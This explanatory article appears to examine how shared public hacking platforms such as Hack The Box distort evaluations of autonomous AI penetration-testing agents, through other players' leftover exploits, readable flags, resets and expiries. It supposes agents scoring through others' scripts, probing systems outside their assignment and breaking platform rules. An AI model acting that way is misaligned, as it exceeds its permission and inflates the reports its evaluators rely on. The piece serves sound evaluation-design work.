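# Hazards of running autonomous attack agents on shared public hacking platforms

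## What public hacking platforms are and why AI evaluators use them

A public hacking platform is an online service that hosts deliberately vulnerable computer systems for anyone to practise attacking. Hack The Box and TryHackMe are two of the best known. Users include students, hobbyists and professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weak points. A user picks a target, attacks it over a network and proves the attack worked by submitting a flag, a secret string hidden where only a successful attacker can read it.

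In the last few years researchers have also run AI agents against these targets, because the platforms are a convenient test of how well agents can break into systems. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, with little or no human help. But the platforms were built for human learners, who share servers, networks, scoreboards and solutions, and most of the hazards come from that sharing. An agent may find a solution that another player left behind, lose its progress when someone resets the target, attack something outside its assignment, or break the platform's rules. How much each hazard matters depends on what the players share, which changed at Hack The Box in January 2026.

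### How a session works

A machine on Hack The Box is a single vulnerable virtual computer, usually running Linux or Windows, that the player attacks over a network.

The player first opens an account. According to Hack The Box's *Introduction to HTB Labs*, a free one covers the 20 active machines and the active challenges (smaller puzzles). The paid VIP+ tier adds retired machines and challenges, and a PRO tier, on sale since 30 September 2026, adds ten simulated company networks.

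The player then joins the lab network through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that makes a distant computer behave as if it were on the same local network. The player needs the VPN because the machines have private addresses unreachable from the open internet. To connect, the player downloads a configuration file and starts the program OpenVPN with it. Players who would rather not use their own computer can rent Pwnbox, a ready-equipped attack computer that they control from a browser.

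The player then starts the machine on the website and receives its address. The attack begins with reconnaissance. A scanning tool such as Nmap lists the services the machine offers, such as a web server or a file-sharing service, often with their version numbers. The player looks for a weakness in one of them and exploits it. The first working access, called the foothold, usually comes with the limited rights of an ordinary user. Those rights are enough to read the user flag, which is generally in the user's home directory, according to Hack The Box's *Dedicated Lab User's Guide*. To read the root flag, the player has to find another weakness, such as a careless permission setting, that gives administrator rights ("root" on Linux).

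Last, the player pastes the flags into the website. Gordon's guide *How to Play Machines*, which Hack The Box published when players still shared machines, advises doing this immediately, because the flag changes when somebody resets the machine. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) counts a test as successful only when the tester has retrieved both flags. Other researchers end the test at the foothold, which makes it much easier, though they call it by the same name.

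### Machines, challenges and multi-machine labs

Hack The Box also offers targets smaller and larger than a machine. A challenge is a self-contained puzzle for practising one technique, often a file or a single service. According to Gordon's *Understanding the Hack The Box VPN*, challenges with a running service run in containers (lightweight isolated environments) at a public internet address and port, so players can reach them without a VPN. Evaluators can usually run a challenge on their own computer instead.

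A multi-machine lab simulates a whole company network. Hack The Box sells these as Pro Labs. Fischer's *How to Play Pro Labs* describes the current range, which includes Dante, a lab for beginners, and Shinra, a fictional power company with round-the-clock defenders and detection software on every computer. The player breaks into one machine and works through the network from there. Some labs name the machine to attack first. For the others, Fischer advises scanning the network thoroughly, so an agent following that advice probes a wide range of addresses before it has a specific target.

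Papers on AI agents use these words loosely. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls its 11 Hack The Box machines "CTF challenges" (CTF stands for "capture the flag", the general name for such contests). The instructions in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tell the agent it is working on a "Hack The Box challenge" when the target is a machine. So a column headed "HTB" in a results table may refer to machines, or to a set of challenges that ran on the researchers' own computers, where no other player could reach them.

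### From shared to dedicated machines

The platform can run many copies of one machine on its list. A copy that several players attack at the same time is a shared instance, and a copy with only one player is a dedicated instance.

Until January 2026, whether Hack The Box users shared target machines or got their own depended mostly on their subscription. Machines for free accounts ran permanently on a few servers, and everyone on a server attacked the same copies. VIP subscribers started machines on demand and were spread across many more servers. In 2024 Hack The Box listed 27 VIP servers in the United States and 28 in Europe, compared with three in each region for free accounts. VIP subscribers could still encounter other players on these servers. Only the more expensive VIP+ tier included personal instances.

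Hack The Box's *Dedispawn for all!* (2026) announced the end of this arrangement on 13 January. From 15 January, every free and VIP user had their own copy of any machine they played. Hack The Box's changelog entry reads "no more shared Machines". The company shut down the VIP servers, which also invalidated the old VPN keys, and gave free and VIP users the same access. They now get newly released machines through the Release Arena, which already offered dedicated copies of the latest release. Hack The Box gave commercial and practical reasons for the change and did not mention AI agents. It cited fewer failures, better performance at peak times, and simpler infrastructure, which would allow more new content.

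The announcement carries one restriction that matters a good deal for evaluators. The change applies only to machines and leaves Pro Labs out.

Players probably share a Pro Lab, although the evidence is indirect. Fischer's guide does not state outright that subscribers work in a common network, but it says that a player who wants the lab rebuilt must send a request with an explanation, which Hack The Box staff examine before they authorise it. That would be an odd procedure if only one player used the lab. In a forum thread, *Why pro labs got rebooted every 24 hours?*, a player complains that a daily wipe of the Dante lab destroyed his work, and another replies that users often break things and the wipe keeps the lab playable. These are players' accounts and not company policy, but they fit a shared lab much better than a private one. An evaluator should assume the lab is shared unless Hack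 The Box confirms otherwise.

### Four layers of sharing

An agent on a public platform shares it with others even when it has a dedicated machine. This sharing happens at four layers, and a measure that closes one can leave the others unchanged.

Hack The Box changed the layer of the target itself, which consists of the running copy's files, accounts, processes and settings. Any player with enough access to a shared instance can alter these for everyone, whereas an agent on a dedicated instance encounters only what the machine's author put there and what the agent itself has done.

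Hack The Box's VPN file puts the player in the same subnet (block of local addresses) as the vulnerable machines. Traffic has to flow in both directions, because many attacks end with the target opening a connection back to the attacker's computer (a "reverse shell"). TryHackMe explains that other users on its VPN can reach a player's address because targets must be able to reach it. A careless scan may therefore turn up strangers' systems, and the agent's own computer is exposed to those strangers as well. Hack The Box's January announcement describes no new barrier between players' connections, and merging free and VIP access may even have increased the number of people using the same entry point.

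TryHackMe offers a partial remedy with its AttackBox, an attack computer that users operate through the browser. TryHackMe's *Networks Explained* says nobody else can enter a user's AttackBox unless the user changes its login settings. This protects the attacking computer, but it does little for evaluators who run an agent on their own hardware and connect it through the VPN.

The platform infrastructure consists of the website, the accounts, the scoring system, the VPN gateways and the physical hosts that run the targets. All players depend on it, and none of it is a target. Even an agent with a dedicated machine can add load to the shared servers and affect the standings. Hack The Box awards a "First Blood", with extra points, to whoever solves a new machine first, so an agent that does so takes the award from a human player. Operators decide in their platform rules whether to allow agents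 on ordinary accounts.

The remaining layer is public knowledge of solutions, which no technical partition on the platform can remove. When Hack The Box retires a machine, it makes official and user-written solutions ("write-ups") available. It publishes none for active machines, but players trade hints in forum threads. In one such thread, *Official Support Discussion*, a stuck player asks for a "nudge for root", and another has already pointed to the tool that would expose the program's source code. An agent with web access can read all of this during a run, and a language model may have learned it in training. The method in a write-up still works even if the flag has since changed.

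Some practice formats deliberately have players share a target. In TryHackMe's King of the Hill, players compete for control of one machine. In the wargames of OverTheWire, an older volunteer project, players log in to a common server. The table covers services whose operators' guides describe the target or the network. In every row, all players share the infrastructure and the public knowledge.

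| Service | Who is on the target | Network around the target | Account given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box machines | One player per copy since 15 January 2026 | Private lab network, through the VPN | Hack The Box; Gordon |
| Hack The Box Pro Labs | Outside the January change; probably several players | Private lab network, through the VPN | Hack The Box; Fischer |
| Hack The Box challenges with a running service | A container that the player starts | Public internet address and port | Gordon |
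| TryHackMe targets over the VPN | Depends on the format | Players on the same VPN network can reach one another's addresses | TryHackMe |

Hack The Box also offers "Dedicated Labs", each for the sole use of one team or organisation, according to its *Unlimited & Practical Cyber Training*. A Dedicated Lab, which is easy to confuse with a dedicated instance, keeps outsiders away, but colleagues who share the lab may still interfere with each other's work.

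### Why evaluators choose these platforms

The most obvious reason to use a public hacking platform is that it saves labour. Someone has to build each vulnerable computer, make sure that the intended attack works and block the shortcuts, and a platform has already done this hundreds of times. Shen and colleagues considered the OWASP Benchmark and VulnHub, which together hold thousands of environments, but rejected both because the environments take considerable effort to set up and have no difficulty ratings. They used Vulhub, a similarly named but different collection of ready-made containers, for most of their tests and added Hack The Box for targets that were harder and closer to real attacks.

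Evaluators also use these platforms because their challenges come with difficulty ratings. Hack The Box grades machines as easy, medium, hard or insane, and players can sort them by how many people have gained user or administrator access to each. This gives evaluators a ready-made human yardstick, though a rough one for agents. Meta found that some models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones in Cybench, a benchmark of 40 challenges from past competitions, graded by how fast humans solved them. Llama 4 Maverick solved 12.5% of the hard challenges and none of the medium ones. Grades based on human solving times are still informative about agents, but a higher grade doesn't necessarily mean a harder challenge for them.

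Evaluators also use these platforms because breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is a crime in most countries, and a platform grants that permission for its targets. In *HackTheBox*, the security company Alias Robotics lists this permission first among the reasons for its own test, followed by the variety of targets, their realism and the chance to compare results with other people's. The permission does not extend to an agent's attacks on other systems.

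Evaluators also value these platforms for their new targets. Hack The Box releases a new machine every week and retires an old one, so there are always a few targets without an official write-up. This is an advantage over any fixed benchmark for evaluators who worry that a model has memorised the solutions. However, agents are also most likely to compete with people for points on these newer machines.

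### Two evaluations and what they leave open

Shen and colleagues built PentestAgent, an early system, in about 2024, judging by its models (including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) and its attack software. It divides the work among four agents: one explores the target, one searches the web for matching attacks, one ranks them, and one carries them out and repairs errors. The researchers tested it on 67 Vulhub targets and 11 Hack The Box machines (nine easy, one medium and one hard).

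The goal on these machines was only initial access, not administrator rights. PentestAgent completed all three stages (gathering information, finding a usable vulnerability, exploiting it) on six machines, all easy. On three others, including the medium one and the hard one, it failed to gather the information but still got credit for the later stages, because the researchers scored each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded. In a comparison using GPT-3.5, PentestGPT, an older tool that relies on a human operator, completed all three stages on two of the 11 machines.

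Web search could let the agent find published solutions instead of working out the attacks itself. Shen and colleagues barred their agent from the Vulhub repository to prevent an unfair advantage there, but they report no similar restriction on Hack The Box write-ups, even though the agent could search Google and GitHub. The agent may never have opened a write-up, but six successes on well-known machines are still weaker evidence of attacking skill than six successes on new ones would be.

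Meta's report covers Code World Model, an open-weight programming model (one that anyone can download and run). Meta compared it with three other open-weight models on ten Hack The Box machines, giving each model ten 15-minute attempts per machine. The agent's only tools were a command line and a Python interpreter, but Meta described the target environment, the types of vulnerability present and the intermediate steps to take. When the agent failed a step, Meta gave it the correct result, such as the name of the vulnerable function, and the agent went on to the next step.

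None of the four models fully compromised any of the ten machines. Meta also took each model's best attempt on each machine and averaged the share of steps completed:

| Model | Machines fully compromised | Steps completed, average over machines | Steps completed, best machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 of 10 | 54.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 of 10 | 53.7% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 10 | 41.9% | 66.7% |
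| Code World Model | 0 of 10 | 41.0% | 66.7% |

The corrections let the agent start every step from the right place, so the average of about half does not mean it could get halfway into a machine alone. The zeros come from four open-weight models from 2025 with a short time limit and simple tools, so they do not show what the strongest current systems can do.

Neither paper makes clear whether its agents met other players. Shen and colleagues describe the virtual machine on which they hosted the Vulhub containers, but they do not say whether they reached the Hack The Box machines on the live platform or in private copies. Meta does not say either, and the blank for the target's address in its instructions would be needed in both cases. Meta's report is dated 11 May 2026, but Meta consulted its web sources in September 2025, so its tests probably took place before Hack The Box abolished shared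 machines. If either team used the live platform, the subscription tier would have determined whether strangers were on the same target, but neither paper names the tier.

Nakano and colleagues report that they ran their experiments on Hack The Box, where GPT-4 using their method completed 78.6% of 103 subtasks on ten machines. A human tester typed in the commands that the model proposed, and so could have noticed if something on the target looked wrong. Alias Robotics let its agent act on its own against eight targets and advertises a "100% success rate", though its own breakdown shows seven full successes and one partial. Two of its published target addresses, 10.10.11.82 and 10.10.11.93, fall within a range that Gordon gives for Hack The Box's lab network. This suggests that the agent ran on the live platform, but the addresses do not show whether anyone else was attacking the same machines.

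## What other players leave on a shared machine

If strangers were attacking the same machines as these agents, the agents could have found what the strangers left behind. Someone who breaks into a computer nearly always changes it, by uploading tools, saving passwords, altering settings or opening a new way in. On a shared instance, these changes remain for the next player to find until someone removes them or resets the machine. They may leave the next player with less to do, or make a solvable machine unsolvable.

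Players usually can't tell what state a shared machine is in. In *Question about resets*, a thread on Hack The Box's forum, a newcomer reports that a target's home page changed completely during about ten minutes of inactivity, and asks how to recognise a machine that nobody has touched. Another player replies that there is no way to tell.

### Leftovers that shorten the attack

Something another player left behind can replace any step of an attack: the foothold, the move to an ordinary user's account that often follows, or the final step to administrator rights.

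On many machines, attackers get their foothold through a website flaw that lets them upload and run a program. In *How does HTB work?*, Dexterplays describes working on a machine called Blunder while new posts kept appearing on its website and somebody else's reverse shell turned up among the files. A reverse shell connects to its uploader's address, so a later agent gains little by starting it, although the file does show that uploading works. A web shell is more useful because it is a page that runs any command a visitor sends. An agent that finds a web shell, or a program on the target that accepts connections from anyone, skips finding and exploiting the flaw.

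Changed settings can have the same effect without any new file. In the forum thread *Please don't leave root.txt extracted to ownership of lower privileged user*, a player asks others to restore a web application's settings when they finish, because otherwise people can run commands on the machine without working out the right settings themselves.

To get from the foothold to a user's account, a player often has to find a scrambled password or a locked archive and crack it with a program that tries long lists of likely passwords. On the Hack The Box machine Tabby, according to players in *Official Tabby Discussion*, this meant finding a protected file and then the right word list to open it. One of them was stuck on this step for hours. A player who has cracked a password may save it in a notes file in the temporary folder, where a later agent can read it and skip the search and the cracking.

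Command histories can reveal even more. Linux normally keeps a file in each user's home directory that records the commands they type. If an earlier player worked from the same account, the file may list every step of their attack from then on, in order, sometimes including passwords. Such histories may be rare in practice, since machine authors can switch off the recording and players mostly complain about uploaded files.

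At the last step, some leftovers only hint at what to do. John Wenning, in an account of his training published by the security company Tripwire, describes the shared practice labs of the OSCP, a certificate for penetration testers. He had limited access to one machine when he saw a file that someone else had put there, which was "a dead giveaway" of how to become root. A player on Tabby also found a revealing file, in a home folder, and called it a "huge spoiler". Both players still had to carry out the step, but they no longer had to work out what it was.

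Other leftovers give an agent root rights directly. On Linux, an administrator can mark a program so that it runs with its owner's rights, whoever starts it. An attacker who has become root can make a marked copy of a suitable program and use it to become root again later. TryHackMe's *A Guide To King of the Hill* recommends such copies to players of its competitive game, though it notes that they are easy to find. A later agent that starts one becomes root without searching for a weakness in the machine's permissions.

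A new account with administrator rights and an obvious password has the same effect, and if the account accepts logins over the network, the agent can skip gaining a foothold as well. The guide also suggests that players add their own login keys to existing accounts. These keys help a stranger much less, because only someone with the matching private key can log in with them.

The largest shortcut is a root flag that another player has left readable, either by copying it to a folder open to ordinary users or by changing who owns the original. An agent with only a foothold can then submit the flag without gaining root. The player who complained about this on the forum also mentioned leftover archives and scripts. Another player in the thread had not yet seen a flag left readable, so readable flags were probably less common than stray scripts.

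Files left by other players can also lead an agent away from the solution. One beginner on Tabby found two directories beside the user flag and thought a file in one of them was the next clue. Later both directories disappeared, and two resets did not bring them back. Another player suggested that somebody had deleted the file to be annoying, or that a user had created it and a reset had removed it. The second explanation fits better, because a reset would have restored anything that belonged to the machine. In *Official Academy Discussion*, a player cannot find something found earlier on the way to another account, and is likewise told that people leave scripts and programs lying around, particularly in home directories.

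### Rules about temporary folders

Many of these files end up in the temporary folder because every account on a Linux machine can normally write there, but every account can normally list the folder's contents too. In *Working on machines and leaving files*, players compare ways to avoid spoiling the machine for others. One works in a subfolder with a random name. Another proposes starting file names with "HTB" so that people know to ignore them, but worries that newcomers would take the label for a hint from the machine's author. A third objects that the usual search scripts will find the files whatever their names are. File permissions don't help much either, because players who exploited the same vulnerability are usually using the same account.

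Operators of shared servers have gone further. Georgia Tech's *Game Rules* cover a course in which all students log in to one account on a common server. They tell students to keep their files in a temporary subfolder with a name that others can't guess, and to keep that name secret. Listing the temporary folder "is not allowed", and staff may empty it occasionally. A player in the Hack The Box thread recalls that Bandit, OverTheWire's wargame for beginners, similarly blocked listing. OverTheWire's *Rules*, in a copy on another website, forbid easily guessed file names and ask players to remove their files afterwards.

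Blocking directory listings stops the most direct search, but keeping files hidden still depends on keeping their names secret. An agent can guess likely names, and a tool that monitors running programs may reveal the full path of a script while another player is using it.

### From a found script to a correct flag

Suppose an evaluator sends an agent against a shared machine with a vulnerable website. To become root, a player is meant to notice that a backup job runs every few minutes with administrator rights, work out that an ordinary user can change one of the files it uses, and write a script that exploits this. Another player solved the machine an hour ago and left a working script in the temporary folder.

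The agent breaks in through the website and reads the user flag. During a routine search, it lists the temporary folder and finds a script whose name suggests what it does. It runs the script, becomes root, reads the root flag and submits it.

| Stage | What the player is meant to do | What the agent did | What this demonstrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold and user flag | Find and exploit the flaw in the website | The same | The ability to get in |
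| Administrator rights | Find the weak backup job and write an exploit for it | Ran another player's script | The ability to recognise and use a ready-made exploit |
| Root flag | Read the flag as root | The same | That the script worked |

The score records two correct flags, so the machine counts as solved under the rule that Nakano and colleagues used, which requires both. The result would be the same if the agent had discovered the weak backup job and written the exploit, because the platform only checks the submitted string.

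When an agent succeeds by using an exploit that another player left behind, the result depends on who happened to be on the machine earlier. The same agent might fail on a clean copy an hour later, so an evaluator who reported the first result could overstate what the agent can do. The agent may still deserve some credit, since real attackers also use whatever they find, and an agent that overlooked a working exploit in plain sight would be a poor attacker.

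### Why an agent may find more than a person

An agent probably runs into useful leftovers more often than a human player does. This is an inference from how agents work, and no experiment has tested it.

Agents list files systematically. This takes little effort, and most agents do it routinely after every new login. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) classified the steps of agents attacking practice challenges and found that 52% were reconnaissance. An agent that explores this much will see a good deal of what is on the machine.

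An agent also has little reason to ignore what other players leave behind. Many human players want to learn, and some are annoyed when a leftover file spoils the puzzle. An evaluator usually tells an agent to obtain the flag, and another player's script is a quick way to do that, so using it is a sensible reading of the task unless the instructions forbid it.

The difference between agents and human players may be smaller than this suggests. Human players run automatic search scripts that turn up the same files, and many will take a shortcut. An agent with a 15-minute limit, like Meta's, may run out of time before it reaches the right folder. But an agent may be more easily misled than an experienced player. For example, it may not check creation dates, which one participant in the discussion of leftover files suggests doing because a file made that morning is unlikely to be part of the machine.

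No study has measured how often AI agents benefited from other players' leftovers. The closest is Milner and colleagues' study of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges. Human reviewers traced the 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's own reasoning and attributed one to a leak from the surrounding material of the run. This is weak evidence about shared machines, because the challenges came from ready-made benchmarks with no crowd of other players, and a leftover would normally show up on the target, outside the agent's reasoning. The study's method might also miss the script in the example above, because it counts a flag as genuine if the agent read it from the target after a real exploit, and the agent's own break-in through the website could satisfy that.

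### Broken, sabotaged and patched machines

Leftovers can also make an agent fail where it would otherwise have succeeded. Much of this damage is accidental. In the Tripwire account, Wenning scanned a machine and worked on it "for an embarrassingly long time" before he scanned again and saw a service that had been missing from the first results. He explains that many exploits kill the service they attack when they fail, and anyone who scans at that moment will miss it. An agent that scans once and plans around the result could spend its entire run on a machine whose intended entrance was closed.

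A changed password can do the same. If the intended path leads through a login page and another player changes the password, the agent may find the original password and still be unable to log in. Players of one easy Hack The Box machine complained that the password stopped working within 30 seconds of a reset. Some blamed vandals, and one suspected the company of doing it to sell subscriptions, but nobody established the cause.

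If another player deletes the flag, an agent can carry out the whole attack correctly and still have nothing to submit. The *Rules* of echoCTF.RED, another practice platform, warn that players who deliberately delete flags or system files may lose their accounts. The rule suggests that the operators take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

A rival can also patch the vulnerability that others need. On ordinary machines, players seem to suspect this more often than it happens. In *Do people patch machines just to f$%& with noobs?*, a player is convinced that someone has patched a beginner's machine. Two others reply that they have never seen a player do this. A few hours later the machine works as expected, and the first player decides it was probably their own mistake. Evaluators should be similarly careful about blaming an agent's failure on sabotage.

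In King of the Hill games, however, players are meant to patch the machine. In TryHackMe's version, which Blackout explains in *King of the hill overview*, up to ten players attack one machine for 60 minutes. Whoever becomes root writes their name in a particular file and earns ten points for each full minute it stays there. The others try to replace it with their own, so the current king has to keep them out.

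The TryHackMe guide tells players to create a backdoor as soon as they have root, then fix the vulnerability they came through. It also suggests changing passwords and login keys, and locking the file with the king's name so that even another root user must unlock it before editing it. Some players then hide or delete the program that unlocks it. The rules forbid removing flags or making the machine unavailable, and players should stop a service only if they can't repair it any other way. Hack The Box has similar rules for defenders in its attack-and-defence game, Cyber Mayhem, where a repair must leave the underlying function working.

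*King of the Hill* (Bock, Hughey and Levin, 2018) describes a related competition for a University of Maryland course, with four teams and a network of machines. Before the contest, each student wrote a program that could, for instance, keep a backdoor open, and the organisers planted it on a machine of the student's choice. Teams earned extra points for finding one another's programs. The designers expected machines to change hands several times until they were "too secure to be taken over again", so they made later rounds worth more points.

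An agent's result in such a game depends heavily on when it arrives and who else is playing. A machine that it could break into in the first five minutes may have no usable hole left after half an hour. The score shows how the agent did against those opponents, but it is a poor measure of whether the agent can exploit the original vulnerabilities. TryHackMe also bans scripts that attack or repair the machine automatically, so an autonomous agent would probably break the rules of a public game.

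### What remains on a dedicated instance

In January 2026, Hack The Box gave every player their own copy of each machine, so a stranger can no longer leave a script there or change its passwords. Other players may still have affected older results from shared machines.

Leftover files remain a hazard in multi-machine labs too. Earlier evidence that players share Hack The Box's Pro Labs was indirect, but n1ck3nd's *HackTheBox Pro Labs POO Review* reports it from experience. The P.O.O. lab has two Windows machines and five flags. On one of the machines, n1ck3nd found PowerView, a common tool for exploring Windows networks, which another player had left there. It was useful because the lab restricted file uploads, and it looked as if the lab's author had provided it on purpose.

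A leftover can matter more in a lab than on a single machine, because a password that one player found on the first computer may open several others. If the Dante lab is wiped daily, as players report, leftovers there last at most a day, which is long enough for an agent to find them. Players also still share wargame servers and King of the Hill machines.

Leftovers from the evaluator's own runs are easier to overlook than those from other players. Evaluators often let an agent try the same target several times. If they don't reset the target between runs, the second run starts on a machine that the first has altered, even if no stranger can reach it. These leftovers may be more useful than a stranger's, since the agent is likely to look in the folders where it usually saves files. If the flag hasn't changed, a copy saved in the first run would also count as correct in the second.

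Meta scored each model by its best attempt out of ten. This is a fair measure of what a model can do in ten tries if every try begins from the same state. If the attempts ran in sequence on a machine that nobody reset, the tenth could begin with tools and access left by the first nine, and one model could benefit from another's work. These leftovers could have raised the share of steps completed, but not the number of machines fully compromised, which was zero.

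An agent's earlier actions can also interfere with its later ones. In *Passed OSCP And One Advices*, jimmyzhang describes spending almost three hours of the OSCP exam on a machine where an exploit didn't work, trying one alternative after another before reverting the machine and going back to the first exploit. jimmyzhang advises other candidates to revert whenever code that should work doesn't. The post doesn't identify the cause, but an earlier failed attempt could easily have left the machine in a bad state.

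Resetting the target does not reset the attacker's own computer. On the teaching platform pwn.college, a student's home directory persists between challenges, and the platform's *Introduction* encourages students to look up their old solutions there. An agent with a permanent working folder can likewise look up solutions from its earlier runs.

Some researchers want an agent to carry knowledge from one session to the next. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes an agent that tries to make other language models reveal a secret flag. The researchers instructed it to save notes on techniques so that it could build on them later. But they kept the flags themselves from passing between sessions. A program between the agent and its targets blanks out the flag in every reply and reports only success or failure. The real flags were in a folder that the agent was told never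 to open, and a researcher read the transcripts of all sessions to check that it had obeyed.

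## Resets, expiries and broken machines in the middle of a run

An agent's notes are useful only while they match the target. On a public hacking platform, the target can change or disappear in the middle of a run because somebody resets it, its time runs out, the VPN connection drops or a service crashes. A person can usually find out what happened and carry on, but an agent that works through a command line may see only that something has stopped working, and it may blame its own attack.

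### How an agent can lose its target

A reset is the usual fix for a broken machine, but it also erases the attacker's work. *Revert a machine*, a help page from OffSec, the company behind the OSCP certificate, warns players that they will permanently lose every change they have made on the target.

On Hack The Box's old shared servers, a reset erased everyone else's work too. Gordon therefore advised players to check that the machine was at fault, and not their own attack, before resetting it, ideally by asking others. According to a player in *Question about resets*, each request appeared in the Shoutbox, a message feed on the website, and other players on the same server had two minutes to cancel it. If nobody did, the machine restarted, which could take another minute. Players on the free servers had a daily limit on resets for each machine, which rose with their rank, while VIP subscribers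 had no limit. One player complained that a new account was trying to reset every machine in turn, and said they had cancelled about ten of its requests in ten minutes.

These rules have not applied to Hack The Box machines since January 2026, because users can now reset only their own copy of a machine. But the platform itself can still fail and interrupt a run. In *Resetting ServMon*, a forum thread from the VIP era, a player requested resets of an unstable machine on two servers. Nobody cancelled the requests, but the resets never finished. Another player had the same trouble and for a while could not reach any machine.

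Whether Pro Labs still reset daily is less clear. The player who reported a full wipe every 24 hours in *Why pro labs got rebooted every 24 hours?* had to rebuild the route between machines and restart the remote-control programs on them each day. The player also mentioned a button for voting on a reboot. Fischer's current guide mentions neither the vote nor a daily wipe. It calls occasional crashes normal, and players have to request a rebuild. Before starting a long run, an evaluator should ask Hack The Box whether the daily wipe still happens.

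A dedicated instance also has a limited lifetime. On the VIP servers, according to Gordon, a machine shut down automatically when its time ran out, and players could extend this to 24 hours at most. Hack The Box's announcement of dedicated instances gives no new limit. Corporate customers can extend a machine's time three times, by eight hours each, according to the *Dedicated Lab Users Guide*. Somebody has to click a button for each extension, so an unattended agent can lose its machine when the time runs out.

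TryHackMe sometimes stops instances early to save money, as BigFawn explains in *Instance Termination & Hibernation*. Players can later resume from the same state if TryHackMe hibernates the instance, but if it terminates the instance, they lose any unsaved progress and have to start a new one.

Other platforms stop a target when the player seems to have left. In Trường (2023), *Lab does not reset after a long time*, a support agent at PortSwigger, which runs free web-hacking labs, says an untouched lab should expire after about 15 minutes. A longer limit applies even to labs in use. An attack agent that leaves its lab idle for 20 minutes while cracking a password on its own computer could return to find the lab gone. The timing may not be reliable, because Trường repeatedly waited an hour for a lab that did not reset.

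A dropped VPN connection leaves the target unchanged, but the agent may lose access to it. The agent's computer may get a different address when it reconnects, and a reverse shell set up earlier will still try to connect to the old one. If a service on the target crashes, the agent's files stay in place, but the agent may no longer be able to get in. The agent may have caused the crash itself, since failed exploits often crash services.

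### What a reset does to an agent's memory

Suppose an agent has spent two hours on a machine in a shared lab. It has uploaded a web shell through a flaw in the website and found a database password in a settings file. It has also noticed a backup job it can probably use to become root. It writes a correct exploit, but somebody resets the machine just as the exploit starts.

The command hangs and the connection closes. The agent would see the same thing if its exploit had crashed the machine or the VPN had dropped. The agent tries to reconnect but gets no response for about a minute. Then the website comes back without the web shell.

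If the platform has started a new copy of the machine instead of restarting the old one, the address may have changed too. BigFawn notes in *How to* that the links on TryHackMe's task page update to the new address within about two minutes. That doesn't help an agent that received the old address in its instructions at the start of the run.

After a reset, the agent's notes are partly wrong. The database password and the flaw in the website are still there, because the machine's author put them there. The agent's web shell is gone, any password it changed has returned to its original value, and the flag may be different. Unless the agent recorded what it found and what it created or changed, it can't easily tell which notes are still true.

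The agent may also conclude that a correct attack was wrong. After seeing the exploit fail, it may record the backup job as a dead end and spend the rest of the run looking for another way to become root, even though the machine has no other.

Memory systems for agents could make this mistake last longer. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested memory additions to two versions of PentestGPT, an older one that needs a person to type its commands and a newer autonomous one. The older version received a list of confirmed findings and dead ends, which the program showed the model before each new planning step. In the newer version, the model could look up what it had already examined before exploring further. Both additions were meant to prevent repeated work, but an agent needs to repeat work after a reset. Neither addition improved results in these tests,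 which excluded runs where the target failed and so don't show how the additions behave after a reset.

The way these systems shorten their history could also affect how they handle a reset. The older version keeps only about forty messages, so by the time of a reset it may have lost the commands that first gave it access. The newer version stores everything in a database, but its planner normally receives only the six most recent observations and any others that the current task depends on. After several failed connections, most of what it receives could be error messages.

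The risk is probably greatest when one agent hands over to another. *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents* (Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a fresh agent takes over when the transcript grows too long or the current agent asks to be replaced. The new agent receives notes on the current position, the network, the open sessions and the attacks tried so far. If a reset came shortly before the handover, the notes could list sessions that no longer exist, and the new agent would have no reason to doubt them.

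Handovers seem to slow runs down even without resets. Successful runs averaged about 102 steps with handovers and 82 without, a difference Vangeli and colleagues attribute to information lost in the handovers. These averages come from only eight and six successes respectively, and the two systems didn't solve exactly the same challenges, so some of the difference may be chance.

A person on the old shared servers could see the reset request in the Shoutbox and cancel it, or use the two minutes to save their commands and submit a flag. On TryHackMe, a person sees an expiry timer next to the machine's address. An agent with only a command line gets none of these warnings unless the evaluator's software passes them on.

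People don't always recognise a reset either. A capable agent may work it out. Once it is back on the machine, it can check how long ago the machine started with one ordinary Linux command, but it has to suspect a reset first.

### The chance of finishing without a reset

Suppose that resets arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and that an agent needs T uninterrupted hours to solve a machine. In a very short time Δt, the chance that no reset arrives is about 1 − λΔt. Multiplying these chances together over the whole T hours gives:

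P(no reset) = e^(−λT)

With one reset every eight hours on average, λ is 1/8 per hour. A one-hour solve then has a chance of e^(−0.125), or 88%, of finishing before a reset, and a four-hour solve has a chance of e^(−0.5), or 61%. Suppose two agents would always succeed on an undisturbed machine, one in an hour and the other in four. If a reset ends the run, they will score 88% and 61%, even though they can solve the same machines.

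If the platform instead wipes the machine at the same time every day, an agent that starts at a random time and needs T hours succeeds only if the next wipe is more than T hours away. The chance of this is 1 − T/24, or zero if the solve takes longer than 24 hours.

Resets probably mattered little for early agents. *AutoPentest* (2025) tested its agent on three easy Hack The Box machines in June 2024 and typically fitted two to four runs into two hours. At the same reset rate, runs that short would avoid a reset about 88% to 94% of the time.

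Some recent runs have been far longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two OpenAI models on a private simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The table applies these times to a public platform only as an illustration.

| Uninterrupted time needed | Chance of escaping random resets, one every 8 hours on average | Chance of escaping a daily wipe, random start |
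|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 61% | 83% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) | 15% | 36% |
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) | 0.5% | 0% |

The figures for the two models apply to a run of median length. Some of GPT-6 Astra's runs may have been short enough to fit between two wipes, so daily wipes would not necessarily reduce its success rate to zero.

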